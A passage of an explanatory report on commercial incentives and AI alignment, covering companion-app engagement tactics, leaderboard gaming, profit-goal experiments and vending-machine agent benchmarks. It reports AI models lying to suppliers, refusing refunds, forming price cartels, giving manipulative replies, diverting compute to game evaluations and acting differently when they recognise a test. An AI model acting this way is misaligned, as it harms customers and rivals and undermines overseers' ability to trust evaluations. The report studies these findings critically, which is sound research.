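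The table also shows where market discipline is likely to fail. Customers say they would abandon an app that sends clingy or threatening replies, so a company has a commercial reason to remove them. The hint held people's attention longest and did not make them more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested the six replies for both session length and lost customers would therefore keep the hint.

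The metric's role in these replies is unproven. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulation comes from training, developers' instructions, or habits that emerged unintentionally. A companion that describes grabbing a user's arm may be imitating romantic fiction. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character's popularity may depend on how well it holds people's attention. Internal records of rewards, prompts and A/B tests could distinguish these explanations. Even if nobody rewarded the manipulative replies, a company that measures only session length will count them as a success.

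Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks, according to WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. Character.ai said it had not reviewed the study and would welcome working with regulators. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not answer WIRED's questions.

### Facebook's ranking change and the Meta settlement

Social media companies trained ranking systems on engagement long before chatbots became popular. In January 2018, Facebook tried to replace a poor proxy for value to users with a better one by changing its news feed to favour posts that would start conversations between people. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, but that the remaining time would be more valuable to them.

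Facebook's new proxy was a points system. An early version gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and thirty for a substantial comment. People also comment when they are furious, so a post that started a fight could outscore one that many readers quietly enjoyed. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed that company researchers had warned of this effect and had found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational to suit the ranking. Facebook replied that divisions in society long predated its product, and that it had adjusted the ranking when it found problems.

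The score determined which posts people saw, and publishers changed what they wrote to raise it. The score's effect on users' politics is much harder to establish because many other things were changing at the same time.

Facebook's owner, now called Meta, later faced a lawsuit from US states over the effects of its designs on children. They alleged that it had built features of Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

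- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift,
- no notifications at night or during the school day,
- no display of the number of likes,
- the option of a feed without personalised ranking.

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. A federal judge entered final judgment on the same day that the attorney general announced the settlement as proposed, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Meta has six months from the judgment to make the changes to its apps, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

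Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major social media companies adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. If they do, the daily limit also falls to one hour. The arrangement makes commercial sense for Meta because it would lose fewer teenagers' hours to rivals with the same limits.

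The time limits cap engagement directly but don't change the ranking system's goal. For the first two hours, Meta can still show a teenager the posts most likely to hold their attention, unless the teenager chooses the feed without personalised ranking. This kind of rule is easy to check because an auditor can count minutes, but would struggle to judge whether an algorithm had become less manipulative.

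Meta and the states settled before the trial could decide whether Meta's features had caused the harms the states alleged. Meta said in a statement quoted by Newsday that it was building on its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens" and urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced advertisements for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, to keep them separate from answers and not to let them influence what the chatbot says. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

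Outsiders can check part of this promise by repeatedly asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements, then comparing how often the answers favour advertisers. A difference would reveal an instruction or filter that OpenAI applied only to the accounts with advertisements. The comparison would miss any bias the model had learned in training, because free and paying users may receive answers from the same model. If OpenAI trained that model on signals that rose with advertising revenue, both groups would get the same biased answers.

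A company can also keep a promise about its answers while changing the rest of the product. Amazon sold advertisers the best places on its results page without changing its measures of quality. A chatbot could similarly give honest answers and still end each one with a question that keeps the user reading next to an advertisement. The public has little evidence beyond OpenAI's word about how advertising affects ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's advertising business is too new for the absence of scandals to prove much.

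### Leaderboard rank

Developers also compete for places on public leaderboards, where a high rank brings press coverage and customers. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these, visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to train reward models. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

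Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of two million contests involving 243 models and found that the Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions of a model at once, under false names, and publish only their preferred score. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025. Google had 10 in the first three months of that year, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

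Choosing the best of many scores raises a developer's result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, then on average

best score = true score + c × σ

where c depends on how many versions the developer tests. It is 0 for one version, about 0.56 for two, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a typical error of 10 points, a developer that submitted the same model 27 times could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high. This advantage would shrink after release if the Arena ranked the model only on new votes. A second advantage would remain. When the versions really differ, the winner is the one that best suits the Arena's voters, who may reward length, charm or confidence as well as correctness.

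Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so these two trials show that selection can change a ranking but do not measure the usual gain. The paper's simulations do not settle the size of the gain either, because one passage puts it at about 100 points for ten versions and another at about 50 points for twenty.

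The study's strongest evidence that the target changes the model is an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned a model several times with the same amount of training, varying only the share of examples that came from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the Arena, when trained on no Arena examples, and 49.9% when they made up 70% of the training examples. It improved little on other tasks. A developer with plenty of Arena data could therefore raise its model's ranking without making the model much better at other tasks.

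Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Testing more versions also brings in more data, since every contest gives the developer another real request to learn from.

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, in the Arena's public ranking, where it took second place. The downloadable version ranked around thirtieth when the Arena tested it later. Voters' approval thus shaped the model Meta advertised more than the one it released, which misled people who chose a model by its rank. Meta had labelled the ranked version as experimental. It replied that it tries out many custom versions, and it denied having trained its models on test questions. The Arena's organisers said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they tightened their rules.

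Several researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models to voters less often than its rivals. They asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. The Arena's organisers disputed several findings and defended testing before release as a way to learn which models people prefer. They have since turned the Arena into a company that sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks.

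## Experiments that give AI systems profit or sales goals

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so outsiders cannot tell how much users' ratings contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. An experimenter can change the commercial goal alone, through the prompt or training, and see how the model's behavior changes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) names both prompts and training as possible sources of deception, along with pretraining texts, which contain many examples of people misleading each other.

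### A profit instruction in a safety review

In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management tested the effect of telling AI models to maximize profit, an instruction that any company might write. Each of eight models played a financial assistant at Meridian, a fictional maker of cleaning products. The model read one internal document, rated any risks it found, and said whether the board needed to know. Some prompts included an extra paragraph that opened with "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and went on to warn the model against both escalating routine matters and missing serious ones.

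The documents were ambiguous on purpose, and in each of them one of Meridian's own experts offered a reassuring explanation:

- Accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The safety coordinator noted that four was still below the five at which the company alerts its board.
- One shift worked 20% of the hours but reported seven of the factory's twelve near misses. Its manager credited the shift's good reporting habits.
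- A new cleaner's average eye-irritation score fell exactly on a regulatory threshold, while its median score fell below it. The regulatory manager relied on the median.

Every model read every document 50 times with each of three prompts, for a total of 3,600 trials. One prompt had no profit goal, one had the paragraph above, and one had a longer version that spelled out the consequences of both kinds of mistake. A panel of three AI models then judged by majority vote whether each answer had accepted the expert's reassurance. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight models being tested.

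| | No profit goal | Profit goal | Profit goal with costs spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
| Change in risk-dismissing judgments | | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |

The result about the board is the more reliable of the two, because the model answered yes or no and no judge had to interpret its answer. With the main profit instruction, the board would receive about one fewer warning for every seven documents. The AI judges were also reasonably reliable, since two people who checked 100 answers agreed with the judges at least as often as they agreed with each other.

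The experiment shows that one sentence about profit can make a model issue fewer warnings, but not that its judgment became wrong. Nobody had established which documents a board ought to see, and the accident report did not meet the company's own numerical threshold. However, the same prompt included a general policy of escalating trends that might foreshadow a serious accident.

With the profit goal, the models also rated the same risks as less severe. Only 0.3% of ratings were "low" without the goal, and low ratings became more common with it. *The Profit Alignment Problem* takes this to mean that the goal changes what a model perceives. But the rating form, as the study acknowledges, did not distinguish danger to people from cost to the business, so a model with a profit goal may have been rating the cost instead of the danger.

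The models' written reasoning suggests that they rarely overlooked a hazard, since more than 99% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit goal. The share of traces arguing that caution makes financial sense, for instance because an accident costs more than an investigation, was 56% without the goal and 46% with it. The share that used money as a reason to dismiss the risk was 24% without the goal and 36% with it. Financial arguments were common even without the goal, presumably because the prompt called the models financial assistants who report to the chief financial officer. The experiment therefore compares a commercial setting with a more explicitly commercial one.

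### Which models changed their judgment

The effect varied widely between models. Under the main profit instruction, risk-dismissing judgments rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini and by about 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Models from ByteDance and Baidu reacted mainly to the longer version of the instruction. Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed under either version, which suggests that something in a model's training can make it resistant to profit instructions.

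These differences also make it harder to generalise beyond the eight models, which are a small sample, especially since three of them produce most of the effect. In most of the study's statistical analyses, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the effect. In the strictest analysis, the p-value is 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. That analysis treats all the answers from one model as related and allows for differences between models and documents.

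The effect extended to other kinds of business. In a repeat with four models and five industries, risk-dismissing judgments rose in every industry, by between 5.8 points in healthcare and 20 points in merger advice. Only the increases in telecoms and merger advice were large enough on their own to make chance an unlikely explanation.

More reasoning may reduce the problem. In So's small follow-up, the shift in o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned at greater length. The evidence is weak, with only ten trials for each combination of settings. But longer reasoning costs more, so if the effect is real, a company that limited reasoning to save money might get more permissive safety reviews without knowing it.

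Newer models have since replaced all eight, and the newest may reason for longer by default. If longer reasoning does reduce susceptibility, as the results hint, the newest models should be less susceptible on documents like these. Testing this would be inexpensive, because the main experiment cost about $123 to run and its prompts and scoring instructions are public.

### Profit, or any business goal?

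A follow-up tested other objectives in 3,240 trials on four models. Its prompts omitted the warnings about escalating too much or too little, so that they differed only in the objective they named.

| Objective | Change in risk-dismissing judgments |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 |
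| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The p-values imply a margin of error of about six points on each figure, so the order of the first seven objectives means little. *The Profit Alignment Problem* calls the objectives that shifted judgment "profit-serving" and concludes that any profit-oriented wording biases a model towards dismissing safety concerns. That label fits "stakeholder aligned" and "reasonable diligence" poorly, because a director who wanted a thorough safety review might use either phrase.

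A simpler explanation is that any goal other than safety gives the model something to weigh against the warning. Without a stated objective, a model reading an accident report probably treats finding hazards as its task. The "profit plus safety" goal adds a competing aim. The "safety only" goal just repeats that task, which would explain why it made the models no more cautious than having no goal. If judgment simply followed the direction of the objective, as the study argues, a safety goal should have produced more warnings.

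Chance could also have distorted the pattern, because all eight comparisons use the same baseline. If the models happened to be unusually cautious in the baseline trials, every business goal would seem to make them slightly more permissive than it did, and a safety goal that made them more careful would seem to have no effect.

Researchers could help settle the question by testing goals unrelated to business. They could tell a charity's assistant to house as many families as possible, or tell Meridian's assistant to keep its reports short. If these goals increased risk-dismissing judgments as much as business goals did, the cause would be competition between goals, and public agencies and charities would face the same problem as companies. If the judgments didn't increase, business goals would be the more likely cause.

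Even before this question is settled, a company that uses AI for safety reviews would do better to give them to a separate assistant whose only goal is safety, since adding safety to a profit goal made no clear difference. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly advised putting employees' hard-to-measure work in a separate job, away from the strong incentives.

### Training on what an audience chooses

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social media users, instead of giving them a commercial goal in the prompt. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles.

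For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the message that the majority preferred, by minimising

loss = −log p(winning message)

where p is the probability that the model gives to that message. This is the same kind of calculation as in pretraining, with the audience's favourites in place of ordinary text. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the audience's comments:

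loss = −log p(winning message) − Σ log p(each person's comments)

Neither formula has a term for truth. The prompts did tell the models to be truthful, before and after training.

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims. In the table, "won" is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% would mean no gain. "Deceptive" is the share of messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

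| Task and model | Deceptive before training | Trained on choices: won | Deceptive | Trained on choices and comments: won | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 50.1% | 1.4% | 50.5% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 55.9% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 52.4% | 7.0% | 53.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 54.2% | 6.4% | 54.9% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 55.4% | 4.0% | 57.5% | 4.8% |
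| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 52.8% | 6.6% | 52.4% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but most of the rises were small. Qwen's social media posts changed the most: disinformation nearly tripled (the paper reports an increase of 188.6%), though more than 95% of the posts still contained none. In one case, the source article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by about three in every thousand, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the same untrained model's pitches.

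The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff between performance and honesty look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from training on choices alone, while the rise in deception came from training on both choices and comments. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with another model's rise in disinformation.

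El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and both became more common after training. The share of Qwen's campaign statements that were populist rose from 27% to 30%. Populist rhetoric is less clearly misalignment than an invented fact is, since a candidate may sincerely hold populist views.

### Did deception do the selling?

The results only partly support the implication of the title *Moloch's Bargain* that the models succeeded by being dishonest. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

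El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, which they described by age, sex, education, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models again won more contests. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Qwen won almost 58% of its sales contests while its rate of misleading pitches stayed at about 1.2%. Llama won 57%, and its rate rose from 2.4% to 3.6%. Training can therefore make a model better at selling with or without making it more deceptive, depending on the model and the audience.

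El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would also have been useful, because training a model further on its own writing might increase its errors regardless of who picks the examples.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is good evidence that success with a simulated audience can carry over to human buyers. It does not show that buyers responded to the false claims, since most winning descriptions contained none.

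Neither the simulated nor the human buyers received the products they chose. After training on choices and comments, one model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A real customer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, and training on sales minus returns would penalise the false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented facts. Voters and people reading the news seldom find out so clearly that a claim was false, so the missing feedback is less of a weakness when the experiment simulates those audiences.

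El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI's checks rejected the election material, but the researchers found no similar restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

### Running a vending machine for a year

A profit goal might have different effects over thousands of decisions than in a single document. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores the model by its bank balance at the end. The model buys stock, sets prices and negotiates by email, and some suppliers try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

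In these experiments, the models receive the profit goal as an instruction, and Andon Labs does not train them. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported these results in September. The balances are averages from games each model played alone, and the conduct column also draws on the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
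| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

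Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. In one game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another game, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its last distributor's prices.

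This kind of bluffing is common in human negotiation, and the models were trained on a great deal of writing about business. The profit goal may have brought out a tactic they learned in pretraining rather than taught them a new one. Lying was also unnecessary, since Astra earned the most and never lied. After subtracting the cost of running each model for the year ($810 for Astra and $104 for Sol), Astra was still a few hundred dollars ahead, although that difference is well within the margin of error.

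Customers fared badly when treating them well earned no reward. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Matching GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds would have cost it about $108 more per game, a small sum for a business that usually ends the year with thousands of dollars.

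The models' treatment of rivals is harder to judge. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that, in a July 2026 game, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify it. Sol had deceived its rivals, but customers were better off once the agreement collapsed. The price agreement harmed the public more than the deception did. In one game, Opus 5 recognised that such agreements could break US antitrust law before moving towards one anyway.

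Management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never intervened. No court fined a cartel, and no customer took a refund dispute to a bank. The simulation therefore shows how models pursue profit when nobody enforces the rules, which is when a commercial goal should influence them most.

### What the vending results can establish

Andon Labs gives every model the same profit goal, so its results only compare models. To measure the goal's effect, it would have to run the same model with a different instruction, such as to run a fair and solvent business. Some of the lies might have appeared even without the profit goal.

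Behaviour under a profit goal can change quickly from one model to the next. Futurism described Claude Opus 4.6 forming a price cartel in the Arena in February 2026. By May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 had given up the deception and threats of earlier Claude models, though it still sometimes fixed prices. It also earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned with the next model, Fable 5. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5.5 later refused to collude but still lied to suppliers.

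A model's behaviour in one test is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. So's profit instruction barely affected Claude Haiku 4.5, yet larger and newer Claude models lied to suppliers for profit. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most susceptible model in So's study, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the cleanest record of the vending models in the table. The Japanese site TechFeed reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among Anthropic's recent models in the company's own tests. Days later, Andon Labs published its account of the broken agreements and ignored refunds. A standard audit may not include the long, competitive and badly policed conditions in which a profit goal can lead a model to misbehave.

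Another difficulty is that the newest models may recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, recalled the research paper behind the vending simulation. The model suspected that failed suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

Models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, unrelated to profit, in which models were given a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and called it very tentative. If the pattern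 holds, good behaviour in a simulated shop would be weak evidence of how a model treats real customers. Bad behaviour might be misleading too, since a model that thinks its customers are imaginary may treat the exercise as a game.

### A test with real money

Andon Labs has since moved the test to real businesses. Starting November 30, 2026, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses of their own invention for 77 hours, with $1,000 to start each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages.

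| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The totals come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Twelve sales are far too few to show how these models treat paying customers, and the rules excluded some of the most likely abuses. The ranking is still a small example of a proxy metric going wrong. Andon Labs ranked the three models by profit, and all three lost money. First place went to the one that sold nothing and spent little, and a model that spent nothing would have ranked above it.

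## Does the market reward safer AI?

In a simulation, a vending agent can profit by ignoring refund requests, but a real shop that did the same would lose customers. If AI developers similarly lose customers when their systems behave badly, market incentives will partly solve the economic alignment problem.

### The case for market discipline

The argument that the market rewards safer AI is most convincing for business customers. A bank whose chatbot invents interest rates has to correct the errors, apologise and perhaps pay compensation. It can count the failures, and it employs people to compare suppliers. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made this case in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said, and compared publishing a model's failures to publishing a car's crash tests.

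Alignment research has also made products better. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the replies of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Researchers had developed this training to make models follow people's intentions, and it also helped turn them into products people would pay for.

Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been less confident. While working at OpenAI, he worried that market incentives could undermine safety, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he still finds commercial pressure harder to bear because of the company's safety work, which suggests that safety does not always pay for itself.

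### When clients pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. For example, the firms could be travel agencies that use the provider's model in their customer service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

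Both sides can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. An agency's cost for each booking is

cost = a + b / s^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra accident cost with only basic safety training (s = 1), and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. The total amount of useful safety training, s, is

s = k + n^ρ

where k is the agency's own training data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the agency's task less well.

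An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can cut its prices and take bookings from its rivals. Those bookings are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so each agency buys more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies selling fairly similar trips (0.8 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each buys about 1.9 times the amount that would maximise that total.

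That may not be too much for the public. If consumers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful trips count too, the five agencies overshoot the best level by only 9%. Two agencies selling less similar trips (0.5 on the scale) would fall 13% short of it. These comparisons leave out the direct harm accidents do to consumers, and including it could raise the best level further.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays the whole cost of training that improves every agency's chatbot, but recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If it charges by subscription, captures half of the benefit, and ρ is 0.5, it does about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still do some themselves. The agencies make up the shortfall, so their chatbots are no less safe, but safety costs more than it needs to. The agencies would all gain by jointly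 paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee.

In an extension of the model, more competition among providers lowers fees but leaves spending on safety unchanged, so it does not solve this problem.

Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophes. The agencies also care only about accidents that harm them. If an agency's chatbot helped a stranger commit fraud and nobody traced the fraud to the agency, b would not include the victim's loss.

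### When an agent wastes its owner's resources

Markets might also restrain an AI agent that pursues its own ends. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements models firms whose agents can divert computing power from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. Each agent maximises

m × profit from useful work + score from the unauthorised task

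where m is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep after any economy-wide disaster.

Suppose AI agents throughout a software industry start diverting computing power from useful work. Less useful AI work gets done, so firms want fewer engineers to work alongside it, and engineers' wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents put some weight on profit, this gives them more reason to return to useful work, though it would have no effect on agents that put no weight on profit.

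The restraint weakens when diversion also endangers other firms. In the model, the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output rises with total diversion. A disaster would cut profits but not change the agents' scores on the unauthorised task. As the danger grows, m falls, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, and they divert more. No single owner can prevent this, because one firm's agent barely affects the total risk.

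In one illustrative example, where a disaster would destroy 99% of output, there are two stable outcomes. In the first, agents divert about 3% of computing power and firms expect to keep more than four fifths of their profits, so agents have good reason to work. In the second, agents divert about 87% and firms expect to keep about 2% of their profits, so agents have little to lose by diverting.

Pinter asked AI models from four developers for more realistic numbers. Their central estimates gave a single outcome, in which 1% to 7% of computing power was diverted and the shared danger added almost nothing to that amount. This is only weakly reassuring, because the result depended largely on the models' low guesses about diversion. In two of the scenarios they supplied, the probability of a disaster was about 68% and 83%.

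Like Tsoy's clients, the firms in this model have a reason to care about bad behaviour to the extent that it reduces their own income.

### What buyers say and what they choose

Much of the public evidence about business buyers comes from the companies selling to them. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's safety-first positioning reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, also credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. However, Fortune's later article suggests that warning about AI so often may feed distrust of the technology.

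Trust evidently does not decide which AI assistant most people choose. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

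Many people do not know which assistants to trust before they use them. Of those who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Some of the gap may exist because people who already trusted Claude were more likely to try it.

Trust may also bring in customers without letting a company charge them more. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent. Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly linked to how much they would pay. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so it does not show what a safer brand could charge.

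People give safety more weight when they are choosing rules for everyone. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14,239 people chose between possible AI policies. Making safety the objective raised a policy's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, while leaving the rules to technology firms lowered it by 2.9 points. One reason may be that a customer who pays extra for a chatbot that refuses to help fraudsters gets almost none of the benefit, whereas a rule would protect that customer from fraudsters using any chatbot.

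### Does Anthropic's revenue show that safety sells?

Anthropic markets itself as the safety-minded developer and has grown very quickly, but its customers buy a capable model and a safety reputation together. Zou's survey suggests capability matters more, at least to individual users. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, but people used it much less for companionship. If people chose Claude mainly for its safety reputation, one might expect it to do best where they confide in an assistant.

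The timing of Anthropic's growth also suggests a larger role for capability. If Mowshowitz is right that weaker models contributed to the company's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026, its reputation for safety was not enough to offset them.

"Safety" can also mean different things to a buyer and to the public. A law firm wants a model that keeps its documents private and doesn't invent cases. The firm gains little from research into whether future models might deceive their developers. Anthropic could earn a great deal from the first kind of safety, but that wouldn't show that the market pays for the second.

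A fair test would offer buyers the same model at different prices and levels of safety. Zou ran an experiment like this on privacy, with hypothetical subscription plans. People would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. They will apparently pay for a protection that is easy to understand and benefits them directly. A similar experiment on protections that benefit other people would be better evidence about economic alignment than Anthropic's revenue is.

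### What incidents cost developers

US law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, so their filings roughly show which harms the companies expect to cost them money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved and checked whether each company disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

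Companies disclosed the risk type to investors for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, Google's Gemini told a student to die in November 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of harm before or afterwards.

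Fraud fell between these extremes, with 42% of incidents of a type the company never disclosed. In most of these cases someone had misused the company's system, for example to run scam advertisements with faked videos, and the victims bore the loss.

Disclosure is improving, though unevenly. The share of all incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, the share was still 96% from 2024 onwards. A missing disclosure doesn't prove that a harm cost the company nothing, and the study leaves out private developers such as OpenAI. But the pattern is what one would expect if companies worry most about harms that affect their own business.

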